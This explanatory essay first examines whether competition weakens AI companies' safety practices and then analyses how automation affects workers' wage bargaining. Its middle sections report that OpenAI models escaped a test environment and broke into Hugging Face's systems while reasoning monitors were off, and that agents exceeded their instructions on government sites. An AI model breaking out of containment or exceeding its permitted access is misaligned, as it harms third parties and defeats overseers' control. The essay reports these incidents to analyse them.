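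OpenAI is the best-known case of a company becoming less careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months of testing.

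The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations may be right. A machine can take an afternoon to run a set of questions that once took a team weeks, so a shorter test isn't always worse. But automated tests mostly look for dangers someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was talking about the kind of discovery that takes people time.

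In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle the gravest risks from its models. A new clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the decision publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

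There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if it is already available elsewhere without safeguards. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards, though not quite to its own level. The promise to announce any change means outsiders would at least find out.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed it to pausing development if the required safeguards were not ready, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition"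 and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore gave up a promise because of pressure it expected.

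The policy shows unusually clearly how competition limits a company's precautions, because it lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation whatever its rivals do. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, it sets a much more demanding standard, recommending that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the worst threats and advise policymakers. It promises to meet the stricter standard only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

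Anthropic has come about as close as any company to saying in writing that it is racing, because its plans fall short of its own recommendations. This gap is an imprecise measure of competition's effect, since a company can recommend expensive precautions to an industry without paying for them, and Anthropic may be unable to take some of them even if every rival agreed.

Dropping a promise also doesn't necessarily mean dropping a precaution. The new policy added regular public reports on risk, which Anthropic aims to have outsiders review. But the change still made Anthropic's restraint less credible. In some of the formal models, a company's restraint can lead its rivals to slow down too, but this works only if they believe the restraint will last.

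*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

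These people know far more than outsiders do about how their companies make decisions, so their statement is good evidence that competition discourages companies from slowing down. It is weaker evidence that competition has led companies to skip precautions, which the statement does not claim. Some of the signatories also set the pace they complain about, and it is easier for them to blame rivals than themselves.

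### Delays and pauses

If competition made it impossible for one company to slow down, nobody would have done so in 2026. Several times, a company did.

In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Two months later it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A company with such a lead is less likely to lose customers to a rival if it holds back a product for two months, so the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind its competitors.

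OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after an accident in July. During internal tests of their hacking skills, some of its models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described significant costs and delays to its frontier research.

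*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

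These pauses rule out the strongest version of the claim, that competition keeps AI companies from ever stopping. OpenAI stopped work that it valued, with rivals close behind, and by December its newest model still ranked second in Artificial Analysis's index. But even a company that cared only about winning might stop after breaking into another firm's computers, because continuing could bring lawsuits or new laws, so caution before an accident is better evidence of restraint.

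Anthropic's next steps come closer to that. In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. The company calls the wait an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

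Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Lifland estimates that if the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

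Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases a new model six weeks late may lose customers in that time even if its research has hardly slowed, so the delay can be a real sacrifice for the company and still do little to slow AI development.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining may also be a smaller sacrifice than it looks. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. The public cannot tell from an announcement. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. They could compare the pause with the company's earlier schedule, but the public would learn the result only if Anthropic let them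 publish it.

### Can companies compete on safety?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Competition can increase AI companies' interest in responsible practices when recruits are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

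The story is plausible, since every leading company wants the same few researchers and losing them hurts. But it rests on the recollections of one executive, who has an interest in its being true. The spread of safety policies also fits the story. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind had another reason to write theirs.

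Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two objections. One is that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whatever their real reasons for joining, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. The more serious objection is that a company that stays ahead to set an example also pushes its rivals to build more capable AI. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Neither gives numbers to show whether the example outweighs the acceleration.

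Recruits and customers also cannot reward precautions they cannot see. Recruits can read a published policy and customers can notice when a product misbehaves, but neither can easily check which safeguards a company uses when it tests unreleased models on its own computers. OpenAI's controls failed during this kind of testing in July.

### Rivalry, ignorance or bad management

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to trace carelessness to competition. The company used tools to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during much of its training and internal work, but not during the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later found that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems.

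Haste could explain the gap, because extending the tools to every test would have taken staff and computing power that a company racing its competitors wants for other things. OpenAI also resumed testing within days of an outage its models had caused, before it understood what the models had been doing.

Ignorance could also explain it, because the models used software flaws that nobody had known about and worked together in ways that surprised the company.

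Poor management could also explain what happened. One team had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI's list of causes includes weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and the company has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

OpenAI does not name competition as a cause. That is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company has little to gain from admitting that it skipped precautions to beat a competitor. A technical investigation might also miss this. Someone would have to ask whether anyone at OpenAI had proposed monitoring these tests and, if so, who rejected the proposal and why. Competition would be a likely cause if the reason was that monitoring would delay a release, but ignorance or bad management would be a better explanation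 if nobody had proposed it.

The explanations can also overlap. A company that is growing fast to keep up with its rivals will probably have new managers, unclear responsibilities and little time to follow up a strange report. Competition would then have contributed to the accident even though nobody decided to take a risk.

Competition has changed what AI companies promise. Anthropic cited it as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's rules now take its rivals' behaviour into account. Competition probably also shortened OpenAI's testing in 2025, although automation accounts for an unknown part of that cut. The public record doesn't show whether rivalry was a cause of the accidents of 2026. The record is also lopsided, because companies announce their own delays, while outsiders mostly learn of cuts to testing through leaks.

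Nobody can observe OpenAI without rivals, but better records would help researchers separate the effects of competition from those of automation and weak management. For each model, they would need the dates when training ended and the model was released, the hours people and machines spent testing it, and the serious problems found after release. If rivalry shortens tests, testing time should drop when a competitor has just released a strong model or is about to. If automation explains the cuts, testing time should fall steadily whatever competitors do, and problems after release should not become more common. Weak management should produce large differences between companies that face the same competitors, and repeated failures of a kind the company already knew about.

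Another test is how a company responds when a rival pauses. A company that is rushing because of competition should become more careful, while one driven by its own ambition should carry on as before. Anthropic did delay its pretraining run after OpenAI's two pauses, which fits the first explanation. But Anthropic also learned something from the accidents behind those pauses about how dangerous its own models might be, and that alone could have made it more cautious. An interruption unrelated to AI safety would be better evidence. If a fire closed a rival's data centre for two months, the pressure to hurry would ease but the danger from AI would not change, and researchers could see whether other companies used any of that time to test their models for longer.

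## How does automation change what workers can bargain for?

AI can raise what a worker produces, but it can also give her employer a way to manage without her. The standard economic model of wage bargaining puts both effects into one formula:

wage = outside option + worker's share × surplus

surplus = output − outside option − employer's fallback

Output is what the firm earns from employing a worker, before it pays her. The surplus is what the firm and the worker together gain by agreeing rather than parting, and the worker's share is the fraction of that gain she gets. Many economists assume the two split the surplus equally, as Leduc and Liu (2023) do in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*.

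Suppose a worker's output is 100, in thousands of dollars a year, and she could earn 50 elsewhere.

| | Output | Employer's fallback | Surplus | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| AI could do part of her work without her | 100 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| AI also makes her more productive | 140 | 30 | 60 | 80 |

In the second row, her pay falls by 15 although the firm has replaced nobody and may not have bought the software. If the firm's fallback rose to 50, the surplus would disappear and she would earn only her outside option of 50, a third less than her original pay, though nobody would have lost a job. If the fallback rose further, the firm would do better without her.

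She gains in the third row because AI adds 40 to her output but only 30 to the fallback. Her wage rises whenever output rises by more than the fallback, as long as her outside option stays the same. AI that needs a skilled person to direct it mostly raises output, while AI that can work alone also raises the fallback. A single update can move a product from the first kind to the second.

If other employers learn to do without people, a worker's outside option, meaning what she could expect to get if she left her job, falls. If she and her employer split the gains from her employment equally, her wage falls by 50 cents for every dollar her outside option drops, even if AI can't do any of her own job.

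### What a strike can stop

A union lets workers threaten to stop work all at once, rather than each threatening to leave alone. The employer's loss from a strike depends on how much business it stops each day, how many days it lasts, and how much the firm can make up afterwards.

Suppose an insurer's 100 claims handlers bring in $100,000 a day, and a walkout stops all of it. After adopting AI, the insurer does twice as much business with 20 handlers. If the software can settle 80 percent of claims by itself, a walkout costs $40,000 a day, less than half as much as before. But if the law requires a person to approve every claim, a walkout stops the whole $200,000, and each striker accounts for $10,000 of the lost daily revenue instead of $1,000.

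AI also changes how long each side can hold out in a strike. An insurer that keeps four fifths of its business can wait for the strikers' savings to run out, while one that has lost all of it has to settle quickly. But a strike fund that could support 100 people for a month could support 20 people for five months.

A long strike also gives the employer time to replace the strikers permanently. An article on OnLabor, a labour-law blog, proposes that American regulators presume an employer is retaliating illegally if it permanently automates strikers' work during a strike over pay or conditions. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that it had already automated much of the work before the walkout. The rule would protect workers during a strike, but it wouldn't stop an employer from automating their work a year earlier because it expected one.

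A shortage of workers can help strikers, but it can also speed up automation. Harry Katz of Cornell University told ABC News that low unemployment after the pandemic had shifted bargaining power to workers. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the same outlet that the shortage of workers had also led firms to adopt technology that could replace them.

### Bottleneck workers

The handlers who must approve every claim work at a bottleneck, a task that holds up everything else until someone does it. In the formula, AI raises their output but leaves the employer's fallback at zero. With an output of 140 and an outside option of 50, each handler would earn 95, more than in any row of the table above.

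In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker's income can rise when AI takes over only some of her tasks. She can concentrate on the tasks that remain, and each becomes more valuable because more output depends on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another. For example, a job with nine of its ten tasks automated may look close to disappearing even though the tenth task has become more valuable.

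A bottleneck task doesn't guarantee leverage for the person doing it. If anyone could learn to approve claims in a morning, the insurer could hire someone else, and pay would soon drop. The handlers keep their leverage only if the work takes scarce skill, a licence limits who can do it, or a union can call them all out on strike together.

The leverage may also be temporary, because a firm has most to gain from automating the work that limits the rest of its business. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows in this model, firms automate every bottleneck, and people may keep only "supplementary" work that further growth doesn't depend on. They could still have jobs, but a general strike would hardly slow the economy.

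*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds an exception for essential physical work. If computing power has an upper limit, and automating an essential physical task would take more than the entire supply, some people will always do that task. This condition is hard to meet, because the supply must be too small even if all of it goes to that one task.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

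The formula describes one worker and one firm, but AI affects many employers at once, so it also changes the worker's outside option. Economists usually study this with the task framework. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy as a set of tasks, each assigned to the kind of worker or machine that can do it most cheaply.

Automation has a displacement effect when machines take over tasks and the people who did them compete for the tasks that are left. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production lets firms sell more and hire more people for the tasks machines can't do. Technology can also create new tasks for people, as computer-assisted design did. Displacement gives some employers a better fallback if bargaining fails, and it worsens workers' outside options across the economy. Productivity gains and new tasks raise output and improve workers'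 outside options.

In this framework, automation always reduces the labour share, but wages can rise or fall. Tools that "augment" workers aren't necessarily good for them either. If software lets each translator do twice as much and customers want only slightly more translation, the price of translation will fall, and translators' pay may fall too.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated these effects for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age and other characteristics, between 1980 and 2016. When automation took over 10 percent of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours by 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and its hours by 26 percent. These comparisons between groups miss any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay. They also come from a period when machines could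 seldom do the new tasks. If AI can do new tasks as soon as people invent them, those tasks won't help workers.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) summarises the balance between displacement and productivity in one number, σ, which measures how easily employers can substitute AI for people. In its model, AI lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one third, σ must be above 3 for wages to fall. Below that threshold, wages rise even as workers' share of income falls.

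The paper places the threshold outside the range of existing estimates, but this is only limited reassurance because those estimates are for earlier automation equipment, and some cover only routine work. Leduc and Liu list values from about 2 to 8 and use 3. AI that can do more kinds of work should be easier to substitute for people, so σ may rise.

### Does the threat alone lower pay?

In Leduc and Liu's model, a firm that fails to fill a job can automate it later. This option gives an empty position value, so the firm loses less when pay talks fail, and wages rise less than productivity does. The effect is strongest in a boom, when workers would normally win their biggest raises, because automation is most attractive then. But the option also makes firms more willing to create jobs, so employment can rise even as workers lose bargaining power.

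Leduc and Liu looked for this pattern in American industries, using the falling price of computers to represent the threat of automation. As computers got cheaper, industries with easily automated work advertised more jobs than other industries, and their wages fell slightly in comparison. When they accounted for union membership, using data from 2000 to 2019 instead of 1985 to 2019, the estimated wage effect tripled but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

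In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used American survey data and found that the possibility of automating a job lowers its pay even where employers haven't adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, which fits the formula. An employer's new fallback lowers a worker's wage by the value of that fallback multiplied by her share of the surplus, so workers who have won a larger share lose more.

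In the formula, a worker keeps her job at lower pay as long as any surplus remains. In practice, union contracts, licensing rules or custom often keep wages from falling. Suppose AI can do the work of the woman who earns 75 at a cost of 60, which gives her employer a fallback of 40. If her pay can fall, they settle on 55 and she stays. If a contract fixes her pay at 75, the firm earns only 25 by keeping her, less than its fallback, so it replaces her. She takes a job worth 50 elsewhere, and the economy is 10 poorer because the firm spends 60 on AI to free up labour worth 50.

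In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) find evidence that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 pushed people out of jobs with rents averaging about 35 percent. A rent is pay above what a worker could get elsewhere. Among similar workers, the largest losses fell between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where the jobs with the biggest rents are likely to be. They estimate that automating the wrong jobs wasted 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

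When a union wins higher pay, its employer has more reason to automate, unless the union also wins some say over how the employer uses machines.

### Law, policy or technology?

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, in a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, blame policy rather than technology for workers' weakness. They point to the decline of unions, the erosion of the minimum wage and policymakers who accepted high unemployment.

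Their historical case is strong. Productivity grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than it has recently, yet unemployment was lower and pay grew more evenly. Since 2000, employment has shifted between occupations about half as fast as it did from 1940 to 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of job displacement. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity jumped, but ordinary workers still got real raises because unemployment was low.

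Bivens and Zipperer also describe the electronic recorders in long-haul lorries. The devices were meant to enforce rest breaks, but companies now use them to avoid paying drivers for time when the cargo isn't moving. The same recorder could prove how many hours a driver had waited at a port. They think the much stronger Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept such a device out of the cab.

But productivity figures are a poor test of automation, because a machine that replaces people and a technology that creates new tasks can both raise output per hour while having opposite effects on bargaining. Bivens and Zipperer also object that economists who blame technology always assume competitive labour markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later study instead allows pay to depart from the competitive level, and it still attributes 52 percent of the rise in wage gaps between groups since 1980 to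 automation. That leaves room for policy as a cause, especially since the study takes the amount by which each job's pay exceeds the competitive level as given, and so can't show how weaker unions affected it.

The formula shows why both sides can be right. Law and policy mainly determine the worker's share and her outside option, while technology mainly determines output and the employer's fallback. With output at 100 and an outside option of 50, the wage is:

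| Worker's share of the surplus | No fallback | Fallback of 30 | Fallback of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (weak institutions) | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% (strong institutions) | 90 | 66 | 50 |

If the employer has no fallback, strong institutions are worth 30 to the worker. With a fallback of 30 they are worth 12, and with a fallback of 50 they are worth nothing. The Economic Policy Institute's view could therefore be right about the past 40 years but stop holding in the next ten. Bivens and Zipperer wrote in 2024 that AI might turn out to be the exception, although they saw no evidence of it yet.

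The effects of automation can also depend on how much power employers have over hiring. Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) found in *Monopsony and Automation* that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages considerably more in parts of the United States where a few employers dominated hiring. A dominant employer may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, which makes a robot cheaper by comparison. Rules that curb employers' power might therefore reduce the damage from automation as well as raise pay directly.

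### What each remedy changes

Sectoral bargaining means negotiating common standards for a whole industry instead of one workplace at a time. In 2026, several American research groups proposed it as a response to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* combines it with boards that set standards for an industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough.

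Sectoral bargaining raises both the worker's share and her outside option, because other employers in the industry have to meet the same standard. Employers that pay more also needn't fear rivals that pay less, which Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* calls a level playing field. The evidence on robots and dominant employers gives some indirect support for this approach. But research has also found that high rents attract automation, so an agreement that covers only pay could lead to job losses.

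A sectoral agreement also binds only companies that employ people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which firms staffed by AI coordinate so well that they become more productive as they grow. Adding people to such a firm brings skills but slows coordination. In the model, large AI firms eventually undercut the firms that employ people and drive them out, and wages fall to what workers could get elsewhere. Even a small employer can hold wages up while it survives, so losing it may hurt workers more than one would expect from its market share.

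A right to bargain over AI reduces the value of the employer's fallback. The weakest version covers only the consequences, such as severance pay, which raises the cost of replacing a worker by the amount of the payment. A veto over the technology could reduce the fallback's value to zero. In *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, the Economic Policy Institute asks Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. The British think tank IPPR wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult or negotiate over its introduction. Disclosure alone doesn't change the employer's fallback, but it can help workers who overestimate that fallback avoid settling for too little.

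Unions have won such terms before. In 1959, nearly 500,000 American steelworkers struck when companies tried to remove a contract clause on new machinery that reduced their hours (Fortune, 2024). After months they won a raise and kept the clause. Film and television actors won their first protections against AI with a 118-day strike in 2023. Both unions could stop much of an industry's production, so their success is weak evidence of what call centre workers could win.

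A deal between a firm and its own staff also can't prevent some of the harm from automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that people who lose their jobs spend less, which mostly reduces the revenue of companies other than the one that laid them off. Because each firm ignores that cost to others, it automates too much. In the paper's account, bargaining over severance reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and the firms would not keep an agreement among themselves.

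Better unemployment insurance improves workers' outside option. By the formula, an extra 10 in benefits raises the wage by 5, but the evidence for this is poor. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of Austrian unemployment benefits and found that wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefits. One likely reason is that most people who leave a job expect to find another, so benefits are a small part of their outside option. In most American states, someone who quits or strikes can't normally collect benefits at all. Better insurance would still help people who lose their jobs, and it would keep up their spending, which reduces the harm in the layoff model.

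There is better evidence that low unemployment improves workers' outside options. The Economic Policy Institute points out that young workers without degrees won significant raises between 2021 and 2023, when they could easily move to better-paid jobs.

Tax reform would reduce the employer's fallback. Bell and Korinek want to change taxes so that they no longer favor buying an AI system over hiring a person. If the tax system makes AI 10 cheaper than it would otherwise be, ending that advantage would lower the fallback from 30 to 20 and raise the wage from 60 to 65. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest that equal taxes might not be enough, because firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay, not with what the worker could produce elsewhere. Those results show that firms automated too much, but they don't show that a tax would stop them. A tax on AI would also fall on tools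 that make workers more productive, unless officials could distinguish them from tools that replace workers.

### If AI could do nearly all the work

In Restrepo's model, wages end up at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. That cost could be high or low. Suppose it is 20 for the worker in the example, which raises her employer's fallback to 80. Every other employer could also use computing power instead of hiring her, so her outside option is only what she would get without a job, say 10, and her wage is 15.

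| | Wage when AI can do some of the work | Wage when AI can do nearly all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 60 | 15 |
| Sectoral bargaining raises her share from 50% to 70% | 64 | 17 |
| Limits on AI halve the fallback | 67.5 | 35 |
| Benefits rise by 10 | 65 | 20 |
| AI loses a tax advantage of 10 | 65 | 20 |

In the second case, workers would gain almost nothing from a larger share of the surplus, because so little of it remains. Taxing AI and human labor equally helps somewhat by removing AI's tax advantage, but AI would still cost much less than people earn today. Going further would take a special tax on AI.

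Of the things workers can bargain for, limits on the use of AI keep the most value, but only if they bind every competitor. Suppose a union contract stops one company from using AI, and a worker there is paid 35 for work that AI could do for 20. A rival could use AI and cut its prices until her output was worth little more than 20, and her employer could no longer pay her 35. By contrast, a law requiring a human doctor to make every diagnosis might hold if patients couldn't get a cheaper diagnosis from abroad. Customers would pay for such a law through higher prices.

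Of the remedies discussed here, only benefits still help a person whom no employer wants. If benefits rose above 20 in the example, nobody would find it worthwhile to hire her, but she would still have the money. Bell and Korinek therefore warn against making people work to qualify for support. Output in Restrepo's model keeps growing with computing power, so there would be money to pay for benefits. But nearly all of that money would go to the owners of the computers, and workers would have to vote for a share because they could no longer get one by threatening to stop work.

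## Has AI weakened workers' bargaining power so far?

No statistic measures bargaining power directly, so the evidence has to come from what workers get and what they manage to refuse. If AI had weakened workers' bargaining power, pay would have fallen further behind productivity, people would be changing employers less often, workers would be winning less from strikes, and new contracts would give management more freedom to introduce machines. The labour share would probably have fallen too. Unemployment is a poor substitute for these measures because it does not count workers who lose bargaining power but keep their jobs, such as a claims handler who settles for a smaller raise because software could do half her work. It also rises in recessions, even when employers have not learned to do without workers.

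These signs suggest that, as of December 2026, AI has probably weakened the bargaining power of a limited group of workers. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, young people have fewer job openings. Wages in these occupations used to grow faster than wages elsewhere, and that lead has shrunk by about half. Nobody has traced a clear loss to AI for most other workers, and a few groups have gained.

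### The record-low labour share

Americans' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output, in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter.

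A second official measure of the labor share covers only businesses outside farming and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. It fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

The labour share of national income is an unreliable measure of workers' bargaining power, although Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls it a barometer of whether labour or capital has the upper hand. The share can rise even when workers are in a weak position to ask for raises. During the Great Depression, it rose from 49.5 percent in 1929 to 52.9 percent in 1932, when nearly a quarter of American workers had no job, according to the official annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis'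 *Shares of gross domestic income*. It rose because profits collapsed faster than pay.

The decline is also much older than today's AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the business measure stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), so it has fallen about 11 points in 26 years. Language models did not exist as products for most of that time. Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to weaker bargaining power, earlier automation and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). For example, a partner in a law firm may take her pay as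 profit instead of salary.

Profits from building AI can lower workers' share of national income further without reducing anyone's pay. If workers receive 50 out of a national income of 100 and chip makers then earn an extra 1, the workers' share drops to 49.5 percent. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, in the second quarter of 2026. That increase is an annualised figure and equals more than 1 percent of national income. If all of it were new income, it would lower workers' share by roughly 0.6 percentage points. But it covers every industry, and AI accounts for an unknown part of it.

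Inflation was probably a larger cause of the drop that quarter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent, faster than productivity, which rose at 1.4 percent. But after adjustment for consumer prices, hourly pay fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, which means prices were rising at about 6 percent a year. The labour share compares pay with the value of output at current prices, so it falls when firms raise their prices faster than their labour costs rise, whether or not anyone uses AI.

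Workers with strong bargaining power would soon win that money back. They had not done so by the middle of 2026, when real hourly pay was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier. In the next quarter, businesses raised output at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours worked grew by only 0.1 percent, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). AI may be letting firms grow without hiring, but output often grows faster than hours for a quarter or two when an economy speeds up.

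Some of the fall may come from how national income is measured. ITIF, a think tank that favours technology, points out in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that national income includes the rent homeowners would earn if they let their own homes. From early 2015 to early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent and rental income by 92 percent. This is a fair objection to the 49.6 percent figure, though rent is too small a part of national income to explain much of the fall. The objection doesn't apply to the business measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes and has also hit a record low.

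### Fewer first jobs

The labour share cannot show whether AI is responsible, so economists have compared workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

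Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4 percent. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them, while the rate at which they left exposed jobs fell. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and are absent where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

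This looks very much like AI replacing beginners, but exposed occupations differ from others in other ways too. The researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths again in two samples of firms, after allowing for some of these differences.

| What the comparison allows for | Young workers' shortfall, firms followed since 2018 | Shortfall, firms followed since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
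| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and home working explain little of the shortfall, but allowing for education removes at least half of it, and the figures in the last two rows could be due to chance. Perhaps something else has hurt graduate occupations since 2022, such as the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Or perhaps AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' plain summary of the study, calls the results descriptive rather than causal. It also says that the gap is larger in ADP's records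 than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

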